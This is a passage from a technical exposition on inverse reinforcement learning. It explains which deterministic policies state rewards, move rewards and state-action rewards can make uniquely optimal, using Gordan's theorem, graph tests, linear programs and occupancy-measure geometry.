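We can read this as a lottery. Suppose we scale the weights to add up to 1, use them as probabilities to draw a state and a rejected action, and put the agent in that state. By the equation, the next state has the same distribution, averaged over the draw, whether the agent takes its usual action or the rejected one. Both options therefore have the same expected value under any state reward. So the usual action can't be strictly better for every pair the lottery can draw, because it would then be strictly better on average.

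### Actions with the same successor distribution

In the simplest failure, only one rejected action has a nonzero weight. That action has the same successor distribution as the chosen one, so their difference is zero and no state reward can make one better than the other. Turner calls two such actions equivalent in that state. Batra gives an example in which both actions in a state lead to either of two states with equal probability.

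Equivalent actions are common in the environments that researchers build. All actions are equivalent in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. In a grid world, an agent in the top right corner hits a wall and stays where it is whether it tries to go up or right. In Ng and Russell's 5 by 5 grid, the founding example of the field, the goal square is absorbing. All four actions there are equivalent, so three of the 75 strict inequalities become $0 > 0$ and, strictly speaking, no state reward makes the policy the only optimal one.

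This tie is usually harmless, since the agent's future is the same after either action. An observer can count equivalent actions as one and require strict inequalities only between actions that are not equivalent. But the tie matters if the observer is interested in the action itself. Suppose that sounding the horn at a red light changes nothing in the model's description of the traffic. No state reward can then explain why a driver never does it, because under any such reward, a policy that differs only in sounding the horn there is just as good.

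### Conflicting demands

Merging actions does not help when the policy's choices require contradictory rewards. In the two-state environment, "always switch" sends the agent from state 1 to state 2, which requires state 2 to be worth more, and from state 2 to state 1, which requires the opposite. The differences are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which sum to zero with equal weights. The lottery here is a coin toss. An agent placed in state 1 or 2 at random is equally likely to be in either state on the next step, whether it switches or stays.

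Each choice in this environment makes one demand, so it is easy to check all four policies:

| Policy | Demand in state 1 | Demand in state 2 | State rewards that single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| always stay | $V(1) > V(2)$ | $V(2) > V(1)$ | none |
| stay in 1, switch in 2 | $V(1) > V(2)$ | $V(1) > V(2)$ | $R(1) > R(2)$ |
| switch in 1, stay in 2 | $V(2) > V(1)$ | $V(2) > V(1)$ | $R(2) > R(1)$ |
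| always switch | $V(2) > V(1)$ | $V(1) > V(2)$ | none |

State rewards can single out two of the four policies. They cannot single out "always switch", which is optimal only if $V(1) \ge V(2)$ and $V(2) \ge V(1)$. Both states must then have the same value $v$, and the formula for the reward gives $R(1) = R(2) = v - 0.9v = 0.1v$. The policy is therefore optimal only under a constant reward, and under a constant reward all four policies tie.

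Ng and Russell's program cannot get around this. For "always switch", the two gaps in its objective are

$$\frac{R(2)-R(1)}{1.9} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{R(1)-R(2)}{1.9}.$$

The gaps in the two states add up to zero for every reward, so the program maximises only the penalty term $-\lambda(|R(1)| + |R(2)|)$. It returns the zero reward for every positive $\lambda$, and can return any constant reward within the bounds when $\lambda = 0$. Adjusting the penalty fixed some of the earlier examples but does not help here. The second algorithm, which counts negative gaps double, also fails. A reward with a positive gap $g$ in one state has a gap of $-g$ in the other, so it scores $g - 2g = -g$. A constant reward scores zero and is therefore optimal again.

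A night watchman who walks back and forth between two gates behaves like this. If he valued being at one gate more than the other, he would stay there. If he valued both equally, he could walk or stand still. He may be walking because he likes to move, or because he wants to check on the gate he hasn't seen for a while, but neither reason depends only on where he is now. An observer who allows only state rewards has to conclude that he is indifferent, whereas a state-action reward can reward switching directly.

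### A graph test for deterministic transitions

When each action leads to a single state with certainty, the condition can be checked on a diagram of the states. The diagram has one arrow for each state and each action the policy rejects there. The arrow starts at the state the rejected action would lead to and ends at the state the chosen action leads to, which must be worth more. Some state reward makes the policy the only optimal one if and only if following the arrows never leads back to the starting state.

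Suitable values must rise along every arrow, so they cannot exist if the arrows form a cycle, because the value would have to rise at every step and still return to where it started. Conversely, if there is no cycle, we can give each state a value equal to the number of arrows in the longest chain that ends there. These values rise by at least 1 along every arrow, and the formula for $R$ turns them into a reward. Two equivalent actions produce an arrow from a state to itself, which is a cycle of length one. "Always switch" produces an arrow from 1 to 2 and another from 2 to 1, which together form a cycle of length two.

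In terms of Gordan's theorem, giving each arrow in a cycle a weight of 1 makes the differences cancel, because every state on the cycle is added once and subtracted once.

The four-state environment from the discussion of Ng and Russell's program shows how the test produces a reward. For its states 1 to 4 in turn, the arrows are

$$1 \to 3, \qquad 2 \to 3, \qquad 1 \to 3, \qquad 2 \to 1.$$

The arrows form no cycle, and the longest chain runs from 2 through 1 to 3, which gives $V(2) = 0$, $V(1) = 1$ and $V(3) = 2$. No action leads to state 4, so no arrow touches it and $V(4)$ can be anything, say 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is $-0.8$ in state 1, $-1.8$ in state 2, $0.2$ in state 3 and $-0.9$ in state 4. This reward satisfies the condition $R(3) > R(1) > R(2)$ found earlier.

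The same diagram shows that state rewards can single out 6 of the 16 deterministic policies in this environment. A state reward can single out a policy exactly when the policy follows some strict ranking of states 1, 2 and 3 by value. There are six such rankings, and each leads to a different policy. The other ten policies include every policy that chooses state 3 over state 1 when in state 1 but chooses state 1 over state 3 when in state 3.

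If every state has one action leading to each state, including itself, state rewards can single out even fewer policies. The agent has the same choice of next states everywhere, so it must always move to the one with the highest value. With 10 states, there are 10 billion deterministic policies, and state rewards can single out only the ten that go straight to one state and stay there.

Turner gets the same number under a slightly weaker requirement, that the agent's route from one given starting state be the only optimal one. Turner's formula gives 8,877,691 possible routes from any given start for an agent with these 10 states, but only ten of them can ever be the only optimal route.

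Fixing the starting state removes the conditions for states that the agent never visits. "Always stay" fails as a complete policy, but for an agent that starts in state 2 the only remaining condition is $V(2) > V(1)$, which a state reward can meet. "Always switch" still fails because the agent visits both states. Turner also proves that whenever a route that no state reward can make the only optimal one is optimal, so are at least two routes that a state reward can make the only optimal one. For example, when the route of "always switch" is optimal from state 1, so are staying in state 1 and moving to state 2 for good.

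### What counts as a state

The result of the test depends on how the observer describes the environment. Suppose the state records the watchman's last position as well as his present one. There are then four states: "1 after 1", "1 after 2", "2 after 1" and "2 after 2". Switching always leads to a state in which he has just moved, and staying always leads to one in which he has not. The arrows run from "2 after 2" to "1 after 2" and from "1 after 1" to "2 after 1". They form no cycle, so a state reward can make "always switch" the only optimal policy. One such reward is 1 in the two states where he has just moved and 0 in the other two.

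This is still formally a state reward, but in the original environment it would be a reward on moves. The enlarged environment has more states, and learning the whole policy in it takes more observations. The observer also has to guess what the agent might care about when building it. An observer who left out the last position would learn from the test that the present position could not explain some choice, but not which feature was missing.

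### Noise does not remove the conflict

One might suspect that these failures come from the artificial precision of deterministic moves. Batra's paper contains an example that shows otherwise, although it has another purpose there, to show that two environments can have the same optimal actions for every state reward and still be distinguishable by state-action rewards. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and every transition has a positive probability:

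| Current state | Chance of moving to state 1 under $a$ | Chance of moving to state 1 under $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In both states, $b$ is more likely than $a$ to lead to state 1. So $b$ is the only optimal action in both states if state 1 has the higher value, and $a$ is if state 0 does. Batra shows that state 1 has the higher value exactly when $R(1) > R(0)$, and state 0 does exactly when $R(1) < R(0)$. When the rewards are equal, both actions are optimal in both states.

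No state reward makes it uniquely optimal to take $a$ in state 0 and $b$ in state 1. The differences for this policy are $(0.4, -0.4)$ and $(-0.2, 0.2)$, which cancel when the first has weight 1 and the second has weight 2. Small changes to the probabilities would change the weights but not the signs, so the conflict would remain. An equivalence between two actions is much more fragile, since almost any change to one of them breaks it.

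With only two states, state rewards can single out at most two deterministic policies, however many actions there are. The optimal policy depends only on the sign of $V(2) - V(1)$. If it is positive, the agent maximises its chance of reaching state 2 from each state, and if it is negative, its chance of reaching state 1. With ten actions in each state, for example, state rewards can single out at most two of the 100 deterministic policies.

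### A linear program that tests any policy

Outside small or deterministic environments, the observer can leave the search for $V$ to a computer. The program looks for the values that make the smallest of all the gaps, $t$, as large as possible:

$$\text{maximise} \quad t$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s'} \big[ P(s' \mid s,\pi(s)) - P(s' \mid s,a) \big]\, V(s') \ge t \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a \ne \pi(s),$$

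$$-1 \le V(s) \le 1 \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The bounds on $V$ only keep $t$ from growing without limit. Setting every value to zero gives $t = 0$, so the largest $t$ is never negative. If it is positive, the formula for $R$ converts the values into a state reward that makes the policy the only optimal one, and each chosen action is worth at least $\gamma t$ more than any alternative. If it is zero, no state reward makes the policy the only optimal one.

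For "switch in 1, stay in 2", the program's solution is $V = (-1, 1)$ and $t = 2$, which gives the reward $R(1) = -1.9$ and $R(2) = 0.1$. For "always switch", $t$ cannot exceed either $V(2) - V(1)$ or $V(1) - V(2)$, so its maximum is zero.

Standard software also reports a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much that constraint limits the optimum. When $t$ is zero, these multipliers are the weights in Gordan's theorem. The observer can use them to identify a set of choices, those with nonzero weight, that cannot all be strictly best under any state reward. In Batra's example, the weights would be one third for the choice in state 0 and two thirds for the choice in state 1.

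Unlike Ng and Russell's objective, this objective never leaves an avoidable tie. In the four-state environment, the best $t$ is 1, with $V(2) = -1$, $V(1) = 0$ and $V(3) = 1$, and every gap is at least 1. Finding this reward proves that a suitable reward exists, but it doesn't prove that the agent has that reward.

The observer can ignore harmless ties between equivalent actions by leaving out the constraints whose differences are zero. If the transition probabilities are estimated from data, the estimates for two actions that both run into a wall will differ slightly. The program may then return a tiny positive $t$ when the true answer is zero, so a $t$ no larger than the estimation error is inconclusive.

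### How many policies are out of reach

No environment in which every state offers a choice escapes the problem. To see why, pick two actions $a$ and $b$ in each state and take the $n$ differences $P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,b)$. The entries of each difference add up to zero, so all of them lie in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. In such a space, any $n$ vectors satisfy an equation

$$\sum_s c_s \big[ P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,b) \big] = 0$$

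in which at least one $c_s$ is not zero. Now let the policy take $a$ in states where $c_s$ is positive and $b$ where it is negative. (Where $c_s$ is zero, either will do.) The sizes of the $c_s$, without their signs, are weights of the kind Gordan's theorem describes, so no state reward singles out this policy. The same is true of the policy that makes the opposite choice in every state. There are therefore always at least two deterministic policies that state rewards cannot single out.

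With exactly two actions per state and no special pattern in the transition probabilities, these two policies are the only unattainable ones, because the differences then satisfy only one such equation, apart from its multiples. In an environment with 10 states, that is 2 of the 1,024 policies. So when the agent has few actions and its movements are irregular, an observer will rarely encounter an unattainable policy by chance.

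More policies fail when the environment has regular structure, as in the four-state environment, where ten of the 16 fail, or when there are more actions to choose from. For example, three states with ten actions each give 1,000 policies. Adding a constant to all three state values, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which action is best in any state, so each choice of values can be represented by a direction in a plane. As that direction turns through a full circle, the best action in each state changes at most ten times. That makes at most 30 changes across the three states, so at most 30 of the 1,000 policies can be the only optimal one.

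### Almost every state reward has only one optimal policy

Still, almost every state reward has only one optimal policy from each starting state, apart from choices between equivalent actions and choices in states the agent never reaches. Turner proves this for any finite environment and any discount factor between 0 and 1. "Almost every" means that a reward drawn at random from any continuous distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

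This is because a tie requires the reward to satisfy an exact equation. If two actions that are not equivalent tie for best, then $dV = 0$ for a nonzero difference $d$. Here $V$ holds the values of some optimal deterministic policy, and for each such policy these values are a fixed linear function of the reward. The tie therefore confines the reward to a flat slice of reward space that has no volume, just as a line has no area. A finite environment has finitely many states, actions and deterministic policies, so there are finitely many slices, and together they have no volume.

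In the two-state environment, the only slice is the diagonal $R(1) = R(2)$. If we draw both rewards independently and uniformly between $-1$ and 1, half the time the only optimal policy is to go to state 2 and stay there, and half the time it is to go to state 1 and stay there. "Always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only on the diagonal, which has probability zero. So nearly every reward makes some policy the only optimal one, but no reward does this for two of the four policies.

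In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. They fix any non-constant state reward and draw all the transition probabilities uniformly at random. Environments with more than one optimal policy then have probability zero. Each deterministic policy is the only optimal one in an equal share of environments, which is a quarter each for two states and two actions.

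"Always switch" still has as large a share as any other policy because "switch" is only a label in a randomly drawn environment. Harwood and colleagues prove the equal shares by swapping the transition probabilities of two actions, which turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. With $R(2) > R(1)$, taking "switch" in both states is the only optimal policy whenever "switch" is the action more likely to reach state 2 from either state. Whether a state reward can make a policy the only optimal one therefore depends on the environment, not on the names of the actions.

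We can also conclude little about hand-built examples from their result. Environments in which any transition probability is exactly zero have zero volume in the space of all possible environments. These include every deterministic environment and practically every grid world. Turner's result covers them because it holds in each environment separately.

The distinction matters for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a probability distribution over rewards and updates it on the observed behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) points out that, for state-action rewards, giving equal weight to all rewards between $-1$ and 1 makes some policies more probable than others before any data is observed, because the sets of rewards that make different policies optimal differ in volume.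 With state rewards, this imbalance can rule out a policy entirely. In the two-state environment, every continuous distribution over $R(1)$ and $R(2)$, including equal weighting, gives "always switch" a probability of zero.

An agent that switches every time may be exactly indifferent between the two states, or it may care about something that a reward on the current state cannot express. Exact indifference has probability zero under any continuous distribution over state rewards, and it would not explain why the agent always switches when it could just as well stay. The behaviour is therefore better evidence against the assumption of a state reward than for the constant reward that fits it.

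## Why can a state-action reward single out any deterministic policy?

A state-action reward can pay the agent directly for doing what the policy prescribes. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$ in any finite environment and set

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

We call this the indicator reward of $\pi$. An agent that follows $\pi$ collects 1 at every step, so every state has the value $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent takes some other action $a$ once and then returns to $\pi$, it collects nothing on that step and arrives in a state that is again worth $1/(1-\gamma)$:

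$$Q^\pi(s,a) = 0 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - 1 = V^\pi(s) - 1.$$

Each departure from $\pi$, in any state, lowers the return from that state by exactly 1, so the reward singles out $\pi$. The transition probabilities don't matter because every state has the same value. The proof therefore holds even when two actions have the same successor distribution, in which case no state reward can distinguish them.

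In the two-state environment, suppose switching earns a reward of 1 and staying earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, each state is worth 10 under "always switch", and staying once before switching again is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. No state reward could give the night watchman this motive, because it depends on rewarding him for walking. Rewarding him only for leaving gate 1 is enough. He then has to return to gate 1 before he can earn again, so switching beats staying by 0.53 in state 1 and by 0.47 in state 2. Similarly, a reward of −1 for sounding the horn at a red light explains the driver who never does so.

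Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove more generally that any policy is optimal under some reward in any environment. Their reward is 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes in a given state and −1 for every action it never takes there. For a deterministic policy, this is the indicator reward minus 1, and the policy is the only optimal one. For a policy that chooses at random, every other policy that takes only those actions is also optimal.

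The construction is so easy that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem of expressing a single deterministic policy "rather trivial". The indicator reward only lists what the agent does, and it keeps rewarding the same actions when the environment changes. Because such a reward exists for every deterministic policy, observing one in a single environment can't be evidence against the hypothesis that the agent maximises some state-action reward, whereas "always switch" was evidence against the hypothesis that it maximises a state reward.

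### A small bonus breaks every tie

The same method also breaks ties when a reward makes the policy $\pi$ optimal but not uniquely so. Batra adds an arbitrarily small bonus $\varepsilon$ to the reward for the policy's own action in every state. An agent that follows $\pi$ now collects $\varepsilon$ more at each step, which raises the value of every state by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that departs from $\pi$ once misses the first bonus but collects all the later ones, so the value of the departure rises by only $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The gap between the policy's action and every alternative therefore widens by exactly $\varepsilon$, and actions that were tied with it are now worse by $\varepsilon$. The indicator reward is the special case where the original reward is zero and $\varepsilon = 1$.

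In the four-state environment, Ng and Russell's program could return the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), under which the two actions in state 4 are equally good. Adding 0.01 to the reward for the observed action in each state makes the observed policy the only optimal one.

If a deterministic policy is optimal under a state-action reward, an arbitrarily small change to that reward can make the policy uniquely optimal. This does not always hold for state rewards. "Always switch" is optimal under every constant state reward, but no state reward makes it uniquely optimal.

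If all the gaps are positive, they stay positive under small enough changes to the rewards, so the state-action rewards that single out a given policy fill a region with volume. A Bayesian prior that spreads over all state-action rewards therefore gives every deterministic policy a positive probability, whereas "always switch" had a probability of zero with state rewards.

### What optimal actions reveal about the environment

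Batra reverses the question in inverse reinforcement learning and asks how much an observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can infer about the environment by learning which actions are optimal for each reward of a certain kind. For state-action rewards, Batra uses the bonus to show that rewards with ties give the observer no extra information, because each is the limit of rewards without ties.

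State rewards reveal the least. Two environments have the same optimal actions for every state reward exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of state rewards in both. Batra's example environment with noisy transitions is one of a pair that meets this condition:

| Current state | Action | Chance of moving to state 1, first environment | Chance of moving to state 1, second environment |
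|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a$ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | $b$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | $a$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both environments, $b$ is the action more likely to lead to state 1 from either state. An agent with a state reward therefore chooses based only on which state has the higher reward, so it makes the same choices in both environments.

A state-action reward can distinguish the two environments by penalizing an action. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let the agent receive 1 in state 1, 0 for taking $a$ in state 0, and −0.2 for taking $b$ in state 0. State 1 is then worth about 1.10 more than state 0 in both environments. In the first, $b$ raises the chance of reaching state 1 from state 0 by 0.4, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 1.10 \approx 0.40$. This exceeds the 0.2 penalty, so the agent takes $b$ in state 0. In the second, $b$ raises the chance by only 0.1, which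 is worth about 0.10. This is less than the penalty, so the agent takes $a$.

An observer who could vary the reward for one of two actions until the agent changed its choice would thus learn how much better one is than the other. Batra proves the general result that if two environments have the same optimal actions for every state-action reward, then they also have the same advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, for each action under every such reward and every deterministic policy.

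The transition probabilities can still differ. The following pair, which we constructed from Batra's formula for a discount factor of 0.8, has the same optimal actions for every state-action reward:

| Current state | Action | Chance of moving to state 1, first environment | Chance of moving to state 1, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a$ | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0 | $b$ | 0.575 | 0.75 |
| 1 | $a$ | 0.425 | 0.25 |
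| 1 | $b$ | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Choosing $b$ over $a$ raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.2 in the first environment and by 0.25 in the second. But for every reward and every policy, the difference in value between the two states is 0.8 times as large in the second environment as in the first. Since $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, the advantage of $b$ over $a$ is the same in both environments.

The formula describes all such pairs. If $P$ is one environment, the others that have the same optimal actions are those of the form

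$$P'(\cdot \mid s,a) = \Big( P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\, e_s (L - I) \Big) L^{-1},$$

where $e_s$ is the row with 1 in position $s$ and 0 elsewhere, and $L$ is an invertible matrix whose rows each add up to 1. (The result must also consist of genuine probabilities.) The matrix $L$ converts the values in the first environment into those in the second. In the pair above, its rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

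If an environment has $n$ states, $m$ actions in each state and no transition probability of zero, the indistinguishable environments near it form a family of $n(n-1)$ dimensions. The space of all environments with the same states and actions has $mn(n-1)$ dimensions, so the indistinguishable ones account for $1/m$ of the dimensions, which is half with two actions and a tenth with ten.

Rewards on triples, $R(s,a,s')$, remove even this ambiguity if every state has at least two actions. Suppose an action has two candidate next-state distributions. We can choose rewards on the next state that average zero under the first candidate but not under the second, and give another action zero reward. The agent will be indifferent between the two actions if the first candidate is right and will prefer one of them if the second is.

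All these results assume that the observer sees the agent respond to every reward in the class. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has one reward, and the observer doesn't know it.

### Rewards on the next state and on moves

Rewards that can also depend on the next state, $R(s,s')$, fall between $R(s)$ and $R(s,a)$. These three kinds of reward differ in which policies they can single out.

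A reward $R(s')$ pays the agent for the state it reaches, one step earlier than a reward $R(s)$ on the same states would count it. If $\gamma$ is greater than 0, the two returns along any trajectory satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \left( \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) - R(s_0) \right).$$

Rewarding the agent for arriving in a state, $R(s')$, instead of for being in it, $R(s)$, removes the starting state's reward from the return and multiplies the rest by $1/\gamma$. The agent has no influence over its starting state $s_0$, and multiplying by $1/\gamma$ doesn't change which return is highest, so the optimal policies stay the same. $R(s')$ can therefore single out exactly the policies that $R(s)$ can.

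A reward $R(s,s')$ can do more, because it can value the same destination differently depending on where the agent comes from. Averaged over the next state, the value of an action is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U_s(s'), \qquad U_s(s') = R(s,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s').$$

We can choose the numbers $U_s(s')$ freely and separately for each state $s$. They determine the values through $V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, U_s(s')$, and then the reward through $R(s,s') = U_s(s') - \gamma V^\pi(s')$. So we only need to check, for each state separately, whether some $U_s$ gives the chosen action a strictly higher average than every other action.

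Gordan's theorem answers this as it did for state rewards, except that the weights now run over the rejected actions of a single state. No suitable $U_s$ exists exactly when there are weights $w(a)$, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

$$P(\cdot \mid s,\pi(s)) = \sum_{a \ne \pi(s)} w(a)\, P(\cdot \mid s,a).$$

A reward on moves can thus single out a policy if and only if, in each state, the chosen successor distribution is not a mixture of the others. "Always switch" meets this condition because switching and staying are certain to lead to different states. A reward of 1 for every move from one state to the other singles it out. State rewards failed because the requirements for the two states conflicted, but a reward on moves can meet each requirement separately.

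A reward on moves still can't single out some policies. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left, go right, or press a button that sends it left or right with equal probability. For any reward on moves, the value of pressing the button is the average of the values of going left and going right, so it can't exceed both. A state-action reward can reward pressing the button directly. When all transitions are deterministic, a reward on moves fails only if another action leads to the same state as the chosen one, as when a robot in the corner of a grid can run into either of two walls.

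A reward $R(s,a,s')$ can also single out every deterministic policy, because $R(s,a)$ is a special case of it. In a fixed environment, it is no more expressive than $R(s,a)$, since averaging it over next states gives an equivalent $R(s,a)$.

The counts below compare the domains in three environments. The third has two states with ten actions each, and within a state, each action has a different probability of leading to state 2.

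| Reward depends on | Two-state environment | Four-state environment | Two states, ten actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, or only $s'$ | 2 of 4 policies | 6 of 16 | 2 of 100 |
| $s$ and $s'$ | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 100 |
| $s$ and $a$, or all three | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 | 100 of 100 |

With only two possible next states, every action is a mixture of the one most likely to reach state 2 and the one least likely to. In each state, a reward on moves can therefore make only one of those two actions strictly best, so it can single out only four policies. The last column shows that rewards on moves can single out far fewer policies than state-action rewards when there are many actions and the outcomes are noisy, even though the two kinds of reward look equally powerful in small deterministic examples.

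### The geometry

These results have a picture behind them. Fix a probability for each starting state, and record the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

This list of shares is the policy's occupancy measure. The shares add up to 1, and the policy's expected return is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, \rho^\pi(s,a).$$

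The return is a weighted sum of the shares, with the rewards as weights. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its shares, the points form a solid with flat sides, and the reward sets a direction. The optimal policies are the points farthest in that direction. If there is only one such point, it must be a corner, because a point inside the solid or in the middle of a side always has others at least as far in that direction. Conversely, every corner is the only farthest point in some direction.

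The indicator reward shows that the points of deterministic policies are corners. Under this reward, the weighted sum is the share of time in which the agent takes the action $\pi$ prescribes. If the agent can start in any state, this share is 1 for $\pi$ and below 1 for every other policy, so only $\pi$'s point maximizes the sum. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) similarly describes rewards as planes that separate the points of acceptable policies from those of unacceptable ones.

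In the two-state environment there are four shares. According to a formula that Skalse and colleagues prove, the number of dimensions is the number of states times one less than the number of actions, which is 2 here. The solid is therefore a polygon, and we can draw it using only the shares of time spent switching. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal chances of starting in either state, the four deterministic policies have these shares:

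| Policy | Switching in state 1 | Switching in state 2 | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| switch in 1, stay in 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| stay in 1, switch in 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first two columns of numbers give the coordinates of the corners of a long, narrow kite. "Always stay" and "always switch" are at the ends of its long axis, and the other two policies are at the ends of its short axis.

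Under a state reward, the return depends only on the last two columns, the shares of time in each state. Going from state-action shares to state shares projects the kite onto the segment between (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). "Always stay" and "always switch" both land on its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). Because the return is a weighted sum of the state shares, it is either highest at one end of the segment or the same all along it. No state reward can therefore make the midpoint better than both ends, and every state reward gives the two policies there the same return.

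The kite also shows that state-action rewards can't express every preference over policies. Skalse and colleagues studied the same environment with a discount factor of 0.5 and computed that rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of its four deterministic policies. The geometry gives the same number. As the direction of the reward turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice and swaps order each time, so the ranking changes 12 times. A state-action reward can put any of the four policies first, but it can't put the other three in every order.

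Skalse and Abate regard this as the more important limitation. In a complex task, training rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. For inverse reinforcement learning from an optimal agent, only the top of the ranking matters, because the observer sees only optimal behavior.

### Random policies and sets of policies

A random policy is not a corner in the geometric picture, and no reward makes it the only optimal policy. If an optimal policy sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both actions must have the highest $Q$ there, so always taking the first is also optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A reward can make this optimal only by making the three moves equally good, and then always playing rock is also optimal.

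A similar difficulty arises when an observer knows several policies that an agent considers equally good and wants a reward under which only these are optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that such a reward exists exactly when, for some list of allowed actions in each state, the set consists of every policy that chooses only allowed actions. Given such a list, a reward of 0 for the allowed actions and −1 for the others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, the optimal policies under any reward are those that choose only actions with the highest $Q$ in each state, so these actions are the allowed ones.

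With two states and two actions, there are 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies, and nine of them come from menus. The other six are the four sets of three policies and the two pairs whose members differ in both states.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already used one of these pairs as a counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. The task is to take a different action in each of two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state, as in an "exclusive or". If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so the two policies that take the same action everywhere are optimal too. This is true for any transition probabilities and discount factor. The instruction "always move in the same direction" fails in a grid world for the same reason. If always going up and always going right are both optimal, so is any route that combines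 them.

Abel and colleagues judge policies only by their value from a single start state, so a policy is the only optimal one if every other policy has a lower value from there. This is more demanding than requiring the policy's action to be strictly best in every state, and some deterministic policies fail it. In one of their examples, the agent never reaches the second state, so two policies that differ only there have the same value. The indicator reward still singles out either policy in the sense used here, because it makes that policy's action strictly best in the unreached state too. The "exclusive or" task fails by both standards.

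To find a reward for a given set of acceptable policies, or to establish that there is none, Abel and colleagues use a linear program:

1. List the fringe, the policies outside the set that differ from some member in exactly one state.
2. Compute the discounted time that each member and each fringe policy spends in every state, or in every state-action pair, from the start state.
3. Look for a reward that gives all members the same return and every fringe policy a return lower by at least $\varepsilon$, and make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible.
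4. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, return the reward. Otherwise no reward works.

Comparing the members with the fringe is enough, because any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing one action at a time. A chain of improvements from outside the set to an optimal policy inside it must pass through the fringe just before it enters, and every fringe policy is worse than the members. With four states and three actions, a single policy has 80 rivals, but only eight are in its fringe. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and of the set.

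Abel and colleagues ran the program on small environments with random transitions, by default with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the sets grew and as the policies in them differed more from one another.

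Skalse and Abate's condition explains both trends. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of them. A pair comes from a menu only if its members differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10 per cent. Of the 85,320 sets of three, only 108 come from menus, and no set of five does, because the size of such a set is a product of four numbers between 1 and 3. (These counts also hold for the start-state standard if every policy can reach every state.)

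Abel and colleagues also tested a looser requirement, under which the acceptable policies can differ in value but must all beat the unacceptable ones. More sets of policies meet this requirement. In their two-state example, the set of all policies except "always take the second action" fails the strict requirement. It meets the looser one if the first action has the higher reward in both states, because the excluded policy then comes last.

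They also checked that an agent can learn from a reward designed this way. In a 4 by 3 grid with a goal and a fire, they chose two very cautious policies that avoid stepping towards the fire, and trained a standard learning algorithm 50 times on the program's reward. It quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it converged to policies that differed slightly from both, because that reward makes less cautious behaviour optimal.

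Adding a second reward solves the "exclusive or" task, which the looser requirement alone does not. Miura requires an acceptable policy to reach a minimum return on each of two rewards, instead of maximising either. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.9, one reward gives 1 for the second action and the other gives −1, and the minimum returns are 2 and −8. A policy therefore passes if its discounted use of the second action is between 2 and 8. The policy that never takes that action scores 0 and the one that always takes it scores 10, so both fail, while the two that take it in only one state pass. Miura proves that enough rewards, each with a minimum return, can separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, provided that no policy in the set has the same occupancy measure as one outside it. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of policies to be excluded.

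## Does a unique optimal policy make the reward unique?

If one reward makes a policy the only optimal one, so do infinitely many others. Letting the reward depend on the action adds to the ambiguity. A state-action reward has more free parameters, so it can explain "always switch", which no state reward can, but the observer then has to infer all those parameters from the same behaviour.

### The feasible set for state-action rewards

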